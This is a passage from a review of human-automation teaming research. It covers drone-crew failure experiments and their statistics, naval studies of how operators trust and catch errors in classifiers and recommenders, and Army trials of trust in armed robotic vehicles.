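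Suppose the pilot gets the altitude wrong 10 per cent of the time after a plain sentence and 50 per cent of the time after a message in shorthand. Relying on it then loses an average of 20 points after a plain sentence and 100 after shorthand. A photographer who always relies on the pilot loses an average of 40 points more than necessary on each shorthand target, and one who always takes over loses 40 more than necessary on each plain-sentence target. A general warning that the pilot makes mistakes could just move people from relying on it too much to taking over too often, so they need to know when it makes them.

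People face a similar choice when they can accept or reject an AI system's advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their minds. The more they trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are based on average behaviour at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts one person's next decision. Both very low and very high trust led to more inappropriate reliance.

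Calibrating trust also helps more when the AI is strong, according to a mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). The model describes people classifying cases with AI advice, as radiologists do with X-rays. It predicts that with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, calibration would make the human-AI team nearly as accurate as the AI alone. A blanket warning about an AI that good could make people reject correct advice.

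People may not learn a machine's weaknesses just by working with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback let a language model change their minds 89 per cent of the time when they had been unsure of their answer, and 44 per cent of the time when they had been confident. They were as likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right. Only participants who were confident and got feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful relied on it at a rate not significantly above chance.

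Drone crews can see for themselves when an altitude is wrong or a photograph is blurred. In tasks without such clues, trainers would also have to point out the mistakes they stage.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Johnson and colleagues calculated in advance that 27 crews would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That number is right for testing whether the groups change differently from mission to mission, but most of their conclusions concern overall differences between the groups, which are harder to detect. If a crew's scores in different missions correlate at 0.5, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized overall difference would require about 90 crews, and 30 crews would give only about a 30 per cent chance. The lack of a significant benefit for automation failures is therefore weak evidence that coordination training doesn't help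 with them.

The recovery result for autonomy failures is also fragile. Each training group faced 30 of these failures. If the control crews overcame 15, the coordination crews would have had to overcome about 23 or 24 to produce the reported p-value of 0.024. With 22, the difference would not have been significant. This rough calculation treats the failures as independent, but each crew faced three, and a strong crew may well overcome all of them.

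A more serious problem is that the researchers apparently counted each target as separate evidence about the training in their analysis of target processing efficiency, which has 934 error degrees of freedom. But they trained whole crews, and 30 crews in three groups leave only 27 degrees of freedom. With 27, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.057 instead of 0.041. The statistic would probably also shrink, because some crews are consistently faster than others.

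The effect was also small. The article gives the effect size as 0.07, but its other figures imply about 0.007, which means training accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in target scores after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

Two other analyses have degrees of freedom that don't match the 30 crews. Those for the anticipation ratio correspond to 33 crews, though correcting them would raise the p-value only from 0.016 to 0.017. Those for trust correspond to 28, so two crews seem to be missing, and the article doesn't explain why.

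The researchers compared pairs of groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. They argue that three groups don't need a correction, which is sound if the overall test is valid and significant. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, the coordination crews would still have a significantly higher anticipation ratio than the calibration crews, but not than the control crews. The calibration crews would still report significantly more trust than the control crews, but not than the coordination crews.

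These results are not corrected for testing several outcomes. Dividing the usual 5 per cent threshold among the six main tests gives about 0.008, and only the single-statement trust result falls below that threshold. This standard is harsh for effects that the researchers predicted, such as the higher anticipation ratio, but more reasonable for the better recovery from autonomy failures, which they had not expected from coordination training.

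### Reading about a machine or practising with it

More recent studies have tried other ways to prepare people for an artificial partner. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (*Model Cards for AI Teammates*, 2025) split 60 people into three groups of 20. Each participant flew one aircraft in a computer game while a rule-based program flew another. Together they had to identify targets and work out which weapons the hostile ones had. Unlike the drone crews, participants could direct the program's aircraft themselves or let the program decide what to do.

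One group read a six-page description of how the program made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another flew a practice round with it. The third learned only the commands. All three then played four rounds of four minutes.

The groups that had read the description or practised sent the program to inspect weapons more often than the third group did, which was sensible because the program's aircraft was harder to damage. The third group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for those who had read the description, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the third group.

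Reading had an unexpected drawback, as many of these participants left all the dangerous work to the program. They typically scored around 1,300, with 600 points for identifying every target and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To earn the large bonus for finishing early, they would have had to inspect some weapons themselves. Those who had practised experimented more, but also reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with guided practice and free exploration.

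So far, guided practice has more reliably changed how people work with a machine than improved their results. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, showed some players early on how to use an AI partner's help and let others learn at their own pace. The guided players worked with the AI much more robustly and tended to score higher. In two earlier pilot studies, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, found the same benefit for teamwork but no improvement in task performance.

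These studies test how people learn to use a working machine, because they included no planned failures. Someone who knows a machine's normal behaviour may notice a fault sooner, but the studies don't measure that.

### Practising with breakdowns

Neither new kind of training in the 30-team experiment clearly helped teams handle automation failures. An older method, *perturbation training*, may work better. Trainers disrupt a team's usual coordination while it is still learning the task, so its members have to find other ways to work together. In ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Nancy Cooke gives system and communications breakdowns as examples of such disruptions.

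*Training adaptive teams* (2010), by Jamie Gorman, Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen, compared perturbation training with *cross-training*, in which members learn about one another's jobs, and *procedural training*, in which they practise a standard routine. Each of the 26 all-human drone crews flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to new situations. Crews with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of those three missions. Cross-training produced the highest average in the other, and crews with procedural training adapted least well.

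An earlier experiment gives some support. In *Knowledge training versus process training*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) found that perturbation training improved performance under high workload, while making crews follow a rigid routine lowered performance in one later mission. Coordination training was less strict, but it also focused on the normal sequence of messages, which may be why it didn't help when a message channel failed.

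Johnson and colleagues considered perturbation training but wanted to test what crews could learn from the pilot's own behaviour. Their schedule may have given crews some perturbation training anyway, because every crew had already faced five other failures, including two lost displays, by the time the message channel failed in the fourth mission. If all three groups learned to improvise from those failures, any difference that the training made would have been smaller. To compare perturbation training fairly, researchers could break a message channel during one group's practice mission, then compare how each group handles its first real failure.

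## How do naval defence simulations introduce machine errors?

In most naval defence simulations, a single operator gets advice from a machine and can reject it, so researchers can count how often people follow the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. Drone crews, by contrast, have to keep working with their automated pilot however badly it behaves.

### Contacts, threats and responses

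Naval crews call each vessel or aircraft their sensors detect a *contact*, and the record of its position and course a *track*. *Go Deeper, Go Deeper* describes a submarine operation in which the command team secretly follows one priority contact but must also monitor all the others, because any of them could endanger the boat.

For each contact, the operator works out what it is, where it is heading and how near it will come (its *closest point of approach*). For example, a ship might be 8 kilometres east and 6 kilometres north of a stationary submarine. If the ship heads due south, it will pass 8 kilometres away. If it heads south-west, it will pass within about 1.4 kilometres. A machine that gets the heading wrong by 45 degrees could therefore make a dangerous contact look safe.

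Identifying a contact can be just as hard, because a distant ship may appear only as a moving dot on a display. According to *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, details such as hull numbers and port destinations may be unavailable, so operators also look for suspicious movement.

Somebody then has to choose a response. A submarine might dive, and a surface ship might send an uncrewed vehicle for a closer look. The crew must also supervise that vehicle remotely. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board, so they depend more on the technology.

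| Job | Example of a machine error |
|---|---|
| Tracking contacts | It misses a change of course |
| Classifying them | It labels a warship as a merchant ship |
| Choosing a response | It recommends the wrong vehicle for a mission |
| Supervising uncrewed vessels | A vessel loses propulsion |

Naval researchers often call a wrong classification an automation failure, but in the drone experiments it would count as an autonomy failure.

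### A submarine classifier that fails late

Much of the research on these errors comes from the University of Western Australia, where Shayne Loft and Troy Visser study how submarine operators use automation. UWA's *Automated track motion analysis to aid the submarine Track Manager* lists a year of defence funding for research on how operators trust and rely on automation.

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants classified contacts, marked their closest points of approach and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second received recommended classifications, and a third had a machine that classified the contacts itself. Late in the task, the machine began recommending or making wrong classifications.

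Until then, the machine that acted by itself looked like the better design. It classified perfectly and lowered workload, and its operators did as well on their other tasks as the group without automation. The recommendations also lowered workload and improved classification, but people who received them did worse on those other tasks.

The failure reversed this advantage. People whose machine acted by itself were less likely to notice the errors than people who received recommendations, and immediately after the failure they classified contacts less accurately than people who had never had automation. Operators of a self-acting machine don't have to look at its classifications, whereas people who receive recommendations have to look at each one to act on it.

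The researchers also measured *return-to-manual performance*, or how well people do the job once the automation is gone. The group with the self-acting machine did no worse than the group without automation. Those who had used the machine apparently still knew how to classify contacts, but were slow to realise that they needed to.

A single late failure better reflects work with a dependable machine than the drone crews' two faults per mission. But each participant can notice or miss it only once, so the researchers need many participants to measure the detection rate precisely.

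The drawbacks researchers find in automation also depend on what they measure. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* describes an earlier 30-minute submarine simulation in which automated lines on a sonar plot helped people interpret contacts' behaviour. The lines improved some judgements of classification and closest approach, but lowered scores on a standard test of situation awareness. The benefit for closest approach did not appear in every version of the experiment.

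### A recommender that is right 65 or 90 per cent of the time

Other experiments use a machine that makes mistakes throughout. In one, published by Bhaskara, Loft and colleagues in 2021, people managed several uncrewed vehicles. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task to test whether people cope better with automated advice that is sometimes wrong if they can see the reasoning behind it.

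The 193 participants, students and members of the public, each completed 120 short missions. In each mission, they chose between two vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. These qualities had different weights, such as 20, 40 and 40 per cent. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, could change its figures. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and participants had 60 seconds to choose.

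The Recommender could overlook a hazard or miscalculate its effect. For example, it might add 10 minutes to a journey when the correct figure was 14. Plan A could still be right despite such an error if travel time had a low weight. Participants therefore had to choose a plan and say whether the information was accurate. They got credit for accepting good advice only if both answers were correct.

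The researchers counted the Recommender as reliable in a mission only if its information and its plan were both correct. It was reliable in 65 per cent of missions for half the participants and 90 per cent for the other half. Half of each group saw the final scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw which hazards the program had counted and how much it had added or subtracted.

| Average result | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
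|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted good advice and judged the information | 88% | 93% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 3.14 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 56.3 | 68.7 |

Reliability made no significant difference to workload (p = 0.10). The fuller explanation lowered workload from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It also helped people accept the less reliable program's good advice about as often as people accepted good advice from the more reliable one.

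The explanation was less useful for catching wrong plans. Among people who had the explanation, those using the less reliable program rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans, and those using the more reliable one rejected 65 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the explanation less carefully when the program was usually right.

That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The test of whether the explanation changed the effect of reliability on rejections was not significant (p = 0.12). The 90 per cent reliable program also made errors in only 12 of the 120 missions, and Plan A could still be right in some of those, so each person's rejection rate depends on at most 12 decisions.

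The difference in trust is much larger, but experience with the program may not be the only cause. The researchers had told one group that the program was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was "highly reliable". Participants also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, whereas a naval operator may wait hours to find out or never find out.

### A classifier that sounds unsure

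A machine could also warn people when it is likely to be wrong. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested this with a simulated submarine periscope. Participants saw 96 pictures of ships and had to identify each as a warship or merchant ship and give its heading. A program called SAM offered an answer, which they could accept or replace with their own.

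SAM was wrong about 48 of the 96 ships. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The researchers told all participants that it worked less well in poor visibility. For one group, SAM spoke in a monotone. For a second group, its voice rose and fell at random. For the third, its voice rose on whichever part of the answer was wrong and fell on the parts that were right, and these participants practised telling the two tones apart.

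Carter and colleagues measured trust calibration with *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often someone accepts right advice with how often they accept wrong advice:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here, *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 85 per cent becomes about 1.04. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

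Among the 93 participants in the analysis, the average d′ was 2.06 with the monotone, 2.16 with the random tones and 4.54 with the informative tones. A person would score about 2.06 by accepting 85 per cent of right advice and 15 per cent of wrong advice, and 4.54 by accepting about 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Giving SAM a humanoid face instead of a camera lens made no difference.

This is a very large improvement, but the informative voice identified errors perfectly. A participant could do very well by accepting only the answers spoken without a rising tone, however little they understood about fog. A real classifier that always detected its own errors could hand those cases to a person. The experiment shows that people will use a reliable warning, but not how they would treat one that is sometimes wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed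 200 missions with a vehicle recommender, and confidence information did not improve their use of its advice.

Participants who heard the informative voice also reported more trust than those who heard the monotone, even though both versions of SAM made the same number of mistakes. People may trust a machine that is often wrong if they can tell when to ignore it.

Carter and colleagues report that trust ratings correlated with d′ in the informative group (0.574) but not in the random-tone group. They print the same correlation, with the same measure of its strength, for d′ and participants' confidence in the advice they accepted. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the link between trust and behaviour in the informative group is uncertain.

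### Errors that nobody scheduled

The machine made real mistakes in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). Participants moved their own ship around a screen with six others, one of which was either hunting or shadowing them. To find it, they had to move and watch which ship responded, which was difficult because every ship made about a quarter of its moves in a random direction.

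From the sixth move, a program highlighted the most likely suspect. It counted how often each ship had moved as a hunter or a shadower would. If a participant happened to travel in the same direction as a harmless patrol ship, that ship could look like a shadower and the program might highlight it, so the program's errors depended partly on how each participant moved. Overall, the program was right 87 per cent of the time.

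The 126 participants in the analysis completed eight trials without the program, 16 with it and two more without it. With the program, their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points to 75 per cent, and they needed fewer moves. But they would have done even better by always choosing the highlighted ship.

Participants chose the highlighted ship in 87 per cent of all trials and in 71 per cent of the trials where it was the wrong one. Patton and colleagues rightly treat the second figure as evidence that people did not follow the program blindly, but participants were not good at telling when to overrule it. The two figures imply that they followed about 89 per cent of its correct suggestions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.7. The program had been right in roughly seven out of ten cases where they chose a different ship.

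A person who agrees with a program's wrong suggestion may not have relied on it, because both may independently mistake a patrol ship for a shadower from the way it moves. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by inserting errors that a careful person could easily spot, but real errors may be most common in the cases that people also find hard. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of simulated ship collisions, therefore sets the program's error rate to rise with the difficulty of the decision.

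Half the participants in Patton and colleagues' experiment also saw a reason for each suggestion, such as the number of recent moves in which the ship had shadowed them. The program could give a convincing reason even when its suggestion was wrong. Seeing reasons raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed wrong suggestions.

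After the researchers took the program away, accuracy fell below its original level, to 50 per cent for people who had seen the reasons and 39 per cent for those who had not, though the difference between the groups was not significant. The fall could mean people had lost some skill, but they also made only about 17 moves in these last trials, compared with an average of 20 across all the trials without the program. More moves generally went with better accuracy, so some people may simply have stopped looking too soon.

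### Newer testbeds with few results on failure

Three newer naval projects more closely resemble a ship's control room, but none has yet measured how people respond to a planned error by an AI adviser.

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian testbed. Participants classify 30 vessels during a 12-minute scenario by counting how many of seven warning signs each vessel shows, such as a switched-off identification signal. Up to two signs mean "friendly", three or four mean "uncertain", and five or more mean "suspect". The signs change twice, so participants have to keep checking.

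So far, only people without AI help have done the task. The 35 participants in the analysis, mostly students, classified an average of 80.8 per cent of vessels correctly. The researchers excluded four others with unusually low results, which raised the average somewhat. Participants identified only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect vessels, depending on the scenario, and usually labelled the rest "uncertain".

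The researchers plan to add Cognitive Shadow, a program that learns from people's decisions and estimates when its own advice is likely to be wrong. They intend to train it on the baseline data. If the people in that data often missed suspect vessels, the program may also learn to miss them, unlike a program that just counted the warning signs. Later participants would then have a realistic machine error to catch.

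The testbed may need a better measure of situation awareness before then. Participants answered 57 to 67 per cent of its true-or-false questions correctly, and guessing would average 50 per cent. With scores so close to chance, the researchers could easily miss a loss of awareness caused by the AI.

The British Intelligent Ship project has tested a much larger set of machines with experienced operators. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes a network that linked ten new decision-making applications with an existing threat-evaluation tool. Some of the new applications planned routes, and others managed power or predicted the effects of damage. In four evaluation events, the last in 2022, Royal Navy advisers used the system in a simulated command centre and rated their workload, awareness and trust.

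These events were meant to show that the applications could work together and to test their usability. The researchers chose not to compare them with existing naval systems because current crews have roles and training built around the old equipment, and some of the new software was less than two years old. This was sensible for an early prototype, but it means the ratings can't show whether the advisers would have been better off without the new software.

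Networked applications can also give conflicting recommendations, even when each is right for its own purpose. One might recommend a turn to avoid a collision while another recommends a course that gives a weapon a clear line of sight. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, describe work on an "arbitrator" that resolves such conflicts and explains its choice. An experiment could test whether operators notice when the arbitrator prioritises the wrong goal.

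The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN had 12 naval professionals operate a simulated frigate with four uncrewed vessels over two days, according to its *Immersive A/B testing* (2026). After they met a suspicious vessel, one of the uncrewed vessels developed propulsion trouble. The researchers recorded the participants' eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and communication.

The trial compared two ways of organising the crew. In one, six people worked in four places, including an analyst ashore who gave technical support. In the other, four people worked in two places. In the preliminary results, the larger crew had a lower workload, smoother coordination and better mission performance.

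The experiment doesn't show how much the propulsion fault affected either crew, because every run used the same scenario and none left out the fault. The larger crew also had two more people to share the work, one of them a technical specialist. Anyone who took part in both arrangements would have known on the second run that a vessel was about to break down.

### What makes naval experiments hard

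Researchers at the US Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific plan to test two systems with human users. One responds to speech and gestures in a command centre, and the other helps people replan missions for uncrewed vehicles. Wong, Bennett and colleagues, in *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, describe four difficulties:

- **Realism.** People easily "solve" a simple scenario, but a realistic planning exercise could take weeks and involve classified information. The researchers propose three versions, from an unclassified disaster-relief mission to a classified exercise from a Navy school.
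- **Participants.** Active-duty sailors with the right experience are scarce. The plan is to try ideas on students first, then check promising results with Navy civilians and sailors.
- **Mission success.** The best result depends on what the commander wants. Using every missile might be acceptable in one battle and disastrous in another.
- **Teamwork.** Most measures are questionnaires. The researchers want objective ones based on the timing, content and variety of people's communication.

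A planned machine error makes the third problem harder. Suppose a planning aid recommends a fast route that uses too much fuel. If the commander cares only about speed, the operator should accept the route, and the researchers have not introduced an error. They need to decide the commander's priorities before they can score anyone's decisions.

A workshop at the same centre brought together 23 specialists and three active-duty sailors to choose research priorities for the Navy. The National Academies had already listed 57 research objectives for human-AI teaming, which was too many to guide funding. The workshop chose five priorities. The top two were measures of human-AI team effectiveness and testbeds for studying these teams, and many other projects depend on both. The participants also recognised that researchers must first decide what they are assessing and why.

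Sharing a testbed, such as the Australian vehicle task, makes experiments easier to compare. After the 193-person experiment, researchers used similar missions to test confidence information and, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, to study whether people should choose how much explanation they see. Because the basic task stays much the same, differences between results are more likely to come from what the researchers changed.

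Agreement on measures may take longer. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) reviewed 51 publications and found that researchers define and measure teams' shared thinking in many different ways. Josten accepts messages as evidence of shared thinking only if they contain relevant information and somebody uses it. The reviewed work needs more testing in real operations.

Poor testing can do lasting damage to users' trust. Jason Wong, one of the Navy researchers, reports that military personnel who tried a badly tested AI prototype distrusted it at once and made little use of it. They still distrusted it after two weeks and several software updates.

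### What trust means when people can overrule the machine

When people can reject advice, researchers can compare what they say about a machine with what they let it decide. But the overall acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose a machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to the right choice:

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
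|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Accepts only right advice | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The second and third operators both accept 90 per cent of the advice, matching the machine's reliability, but only one of them is judging each case rather than guessing. Patton and colleagues' participants also followed their program at a rate matching its reliability, 87 per cent, even though they followed most of its mistakes. To measure calibration, researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

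Drone crews cannot produce such rates because they have no replacement for the pilot. Their trust rating is mainly an opinion of a teammate they have to work with, while a naval operator's rating is closer to a judgement about whether advice is worth taking. The two ratings can reasonably differ, because someone might happily use a classifier that is wrong half the time, if its errors are easy to spot and correct, but strongly dislike depending on a pilot with the same record.

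The submarine machine that classified contacts by itself falls between these cases. An operator could correct it, but only after noticing an error. An operator who left its decision alone might have trusted it, or might not have looked at it.

Trust ratings are also easier to interpret when the operator works alone. A drone navigator may trust a machine pilot less because the photographer keeps complaining about it, whereas a lone operator's opinion comes mostly from the machine and the instructions. The statistics are simpler too, because each participant provides an independent result. But experiments with one operator can't show whether a teammate would have caught the mistake or talked the operator out of a correct suspicion.

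When a machine errs at a steady rate, trust ratings partly reflect how often people think it is wrong. After a scheduled breakdown, they reflect people's reaction to that failure. The timing of the questionnaire matters in both cases. The hijacking probably lowered the drone crews' final ratings. Patton and colleagues asked about trust just after participants had struggled through two trials without the program, which may have made it seem more trustworthy than it had while they were using it.

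A single rating can also hide differences between machines. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 participants several automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, and studied how they divided their attention. Someone who watches the least reliable display closely and mostly ignores the most reliable one may be well calibrated, but an overall question about "the automation" would not reveal this.

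People who know how reliable a machine is may still not know which of its warnings to believe. According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, operators who search sonar data for undersea threats may inspect an entire set without finding one. If one object in 1,000 is a threat, a machine that correctly classifies 90 per cent of threats and 90 per cent of harmless objects will raise about 100 false alarms for every threat it finds. Patton and colleagues' participants knew that every trial contained a hostile ship, so they never had to decide whether there was a threat at all.

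## Do the results carry over to real crews and current AI?

Most participants in these experiments were students who could lose only points, and the pilot in the drone failure studies was a researcher imitating software from the 2010s. A working crew is trained, faces real danger, and probably uses a newer machine. Each difference could change the results. Trained people may notice a fault sooner because they know what normal operation looks like. Danger may make them check the machine more often, or leave them less attention for checking. A machine that writes fluent English may prevent some misunderstandings but make others harder to notice.

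### Which parts of the job have to be real?

Cooke and colleagues argued that a laboratory task has to keep the mental and team demands of a job but doesn't have to look like it. Their argument depends on why crews fail. Suppose a real pilot's altitude display goes blank, and the photographer can see the altitude but doesn't think to send it. The crew fails because the person who has the information doesn't share it with the person who needs it. If a simulator divides knowledge among students in the same way, they should fail for the same reason, even at plain monitors.

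Asiala, McCarthy and Huang took a similar view in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), when they looked for a testbed for Sonalysts, a US company that develops military simulations. They classify testbeds by how much team members depend on each other, how closely the task resembles the real job, and how sophisticated the machine agents can be. They think interdependence is probably the most important. It ranges from a call centre, where each worker handles separate calls, to a team in which any member may need to exchange information with any other. The drone task is near the upper end. For their own research they cared less about resemblance, but wanted "psychological fidelity", meaning that people should process information much as they would in the real job.

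Researchers can check part of this directly by giving real drone crews and laboratory crews the same two short scales, which Arthur and colleagues published in 2005 and Asiala and colleagues describe. One scale measures how work flows between team members, and the other measures how much each task requires working with others. If the real crews reported a different flow of work from the laboratory crews, the simulation would have failed by its own standard.

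Changing one feature at a time would give stronger evidence. If the argument is right, making the consoles more realistic should barely affect how often crews recover from a fault, but showing every display to every member should affect it a lot. Experienced drone crews should also outperform students once they have learned the unfamiliar controls. If they don't, the task is probably measuring something other than skill at the job. The most direct test would be to rank crews by how well they handle a blank display in the laboratory, then check whether the ranking predicts how well they handle one in a field exercise.

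It can be hard to tell in advance which features are superficial. Replacing headsets with typed chat probably made a dead message channel much harder to notice, even though it looked like just a change of equipment.

### Cadets in a simulator and soldiers on a firing range

Two US Army studies are closer to field conditions. In both, crews remotely controlled an armed robotic vehicle, but neither study included scheduled failures.

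In *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) tested pairs of West Point cadets in a simulator for the Army's Wingman programme. The simulator ran the real vehicle's software on a virtual firing range. One cadet controlled the robot's movement and the other its weapon. A retired Army master gunner played their commander. The cadets had five minutes of training and a practice run, then two exercises with five target engagements each. Targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for 50 seconds, the Army's standard, in the second.

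*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers from one platoon fired live ammunition. In both studies, a crew needed at least 70 out of 100 points to qualify on an engagement.

| | Cadets in the simulator | Soldiers on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24, in 12 pairs | 12 trained, with four robotic-vehicle crews scored |
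| Preparation | Five minutes of training and a practice run | Simulator training, then field training |
| Engagements at the qualifying standard | 58 of 120 | 23 of 28 |
| Trust ratings, from 1 to 7 | 4.4 and 4.6 for the weapon's autonomy, and at least 5.3 for the vehicle's | 1.6 from operators and 3.5 from gunners for the vehicle's trustworthiness |

The soldiers shot much better than the cadets and trusted their machine much less. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand, so they could score well without relying on the autonomy. Drone crews in the laboratory never had the option of working by hand.

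The difference in trust has too many possible causes to be attributed to real danger. The soldiers used a prototype that had technical problems, including faulty displays, and a speed limit whenever it drove itself. In discussions afterwards, they raised concerns about both safety and reliability. They were also more experienced than the cadets and answered different questions. The ratings came from very few people, too. Only eight soldiers had trained as operators or gunners, but the averages fit seven ratings from operators and six from gunners, so some soldiers probably rated the vehicle more than once.

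The simulator study may also have made the machine look better than it was. Schaefer and colleagues recruited 48 cadets but excluded 20 because of technical difficulties or because one or both partners didn't turn up. Such exclusions are normal in a study of working equipment, but they mean that the simulator ratings came mostly from people whose equipment worked, while the soldiers' ratings included the breakdowns.

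The Army could easily have separated some of these causes by giving the soldiers a trust questionnaire at the end of their simulation training, before the live firing in the field. Any later fall in their trust could still have come from either the danger or the breakdowns, but not from differences between soldiers and cadets.

The simulator probably reproduced little of the emotion of combat. The cadets' faces showed little expression, which Schaefer and colleagues suggest may be because the task was not very emotional or because cadets learn self-control. The researchers also tried to detect from wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. Their best model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and it used the weapon operator's wrist movements instead of heart activity or sweat. Detecting trust with the same wristband would presumably be harder.

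### Did the laboratory patterns reappear?

The soldiers' low ratings fit the laboratory finding that failures reduce trust, but nobody asked for ratings before the problems began. The soldiers might have distrusted a new armed robot even if it had worked perfectly.

Distrust may also spread within a crew. The gunners gave the vehicle's autonomous driving an average of only 2.0 out of 7, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators, who had used it, may have influenced them. Researchers could test this by asking each person for a rating before the crew can talk.

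Cadet pairs that hit their targets faster in the second exercise reported more trust in the weapon's autonomy, with a correlation of −0.627 between hit time and trust. Schaefer and colleagues call the correlation significant but report a p-value of 0.060. A correlation of that size across 12 pairs should give a p-value of about 0.03, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Even if the link is real, the pairs may have trusted the autonomy more because they did well.

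The evidence on communication is thinner. In transcripts of four live-fire runs, words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6 to 8 per cent of the language in most runs but only about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring run. Good crews may share more of what they see, as the drone crews did when they pushed information, or a crew that is slow to find its targets may have less to describe. In the cadet study, most of the talk was instructions from the commander, so Schaefer and colleagues could not usefully analyse who volunteered information to whom.

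No one has tested the drone experiments' most specific findings in either setting. The Army studies had no planned faults, so they can't show whether soldiers recover from misunderstandings as often as students do, miss a hijacking, or benefit from coordination training. The small naval trials with professionals don't show this either.

### What experts want from the next testbeds

Sonalysts published two surveys and then its comparison of testbeds, all under the same title. In the first survey, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) questioned 12 of the company's employees who had military backgrounds. The employees would accept a stand-in for a military task, such as search and rescue or a game of capture the flag, as long as it gave teams large amounts of data and complex decisions to make. They also wanted surprises, time pressure, several teams working together, and speech as well as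 chat. Adding speech would address one weakness of the drone simulator.

Their wishes for machine teammates relate closely to failure. They agreed strongly that a machine should report its progress and changes in its state (4.67 out of 5) and warn people when it is likely to fail (4.25). They said erratic actions, surprises and faulty information would damage their trust. However, these respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents, so their answers are better evidence of what commanders expect than of how they would behave.

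In the second survey, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) questioned researchers in the field. Eleven of the 19 they invited took part, and eight finished. The researchers most wanted a testbed to record task outcomes and communication between teammates (both rated 4.78 out of 5). Two asked for machine teammates with adjustable reliability. Another suggestion was to make tasks hard enough that the machine would perform poorly without a script. This would produce more natural errors but bring back the problem of each crew facing different ones.

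The researchers disagreed about whether the task had to match military operations. Their ratings ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with a lukewarm average, yet several asked for military realism in their written answers. McCarthy and colleagues wondered whether the word "isomorphic" in the question had confused people. The respondents may also have had different uses in mind, since developing a general theory of teamwork requires less military detail than deciding whether to buy a particular vehicle.

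Asiala and colleagues then scored 11 existing testbeds, each on a scale with a maximum of 150 points. The drone station was not among them. ASIST Dragon, a bomb-disposal task in the video game *Minecraft*, got 101 from both evaluators. A testbed based on the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights* got 94 and 106. The kitchen game *Overcooked! 2*, which researchers could not modify, came last with 36 and 27.

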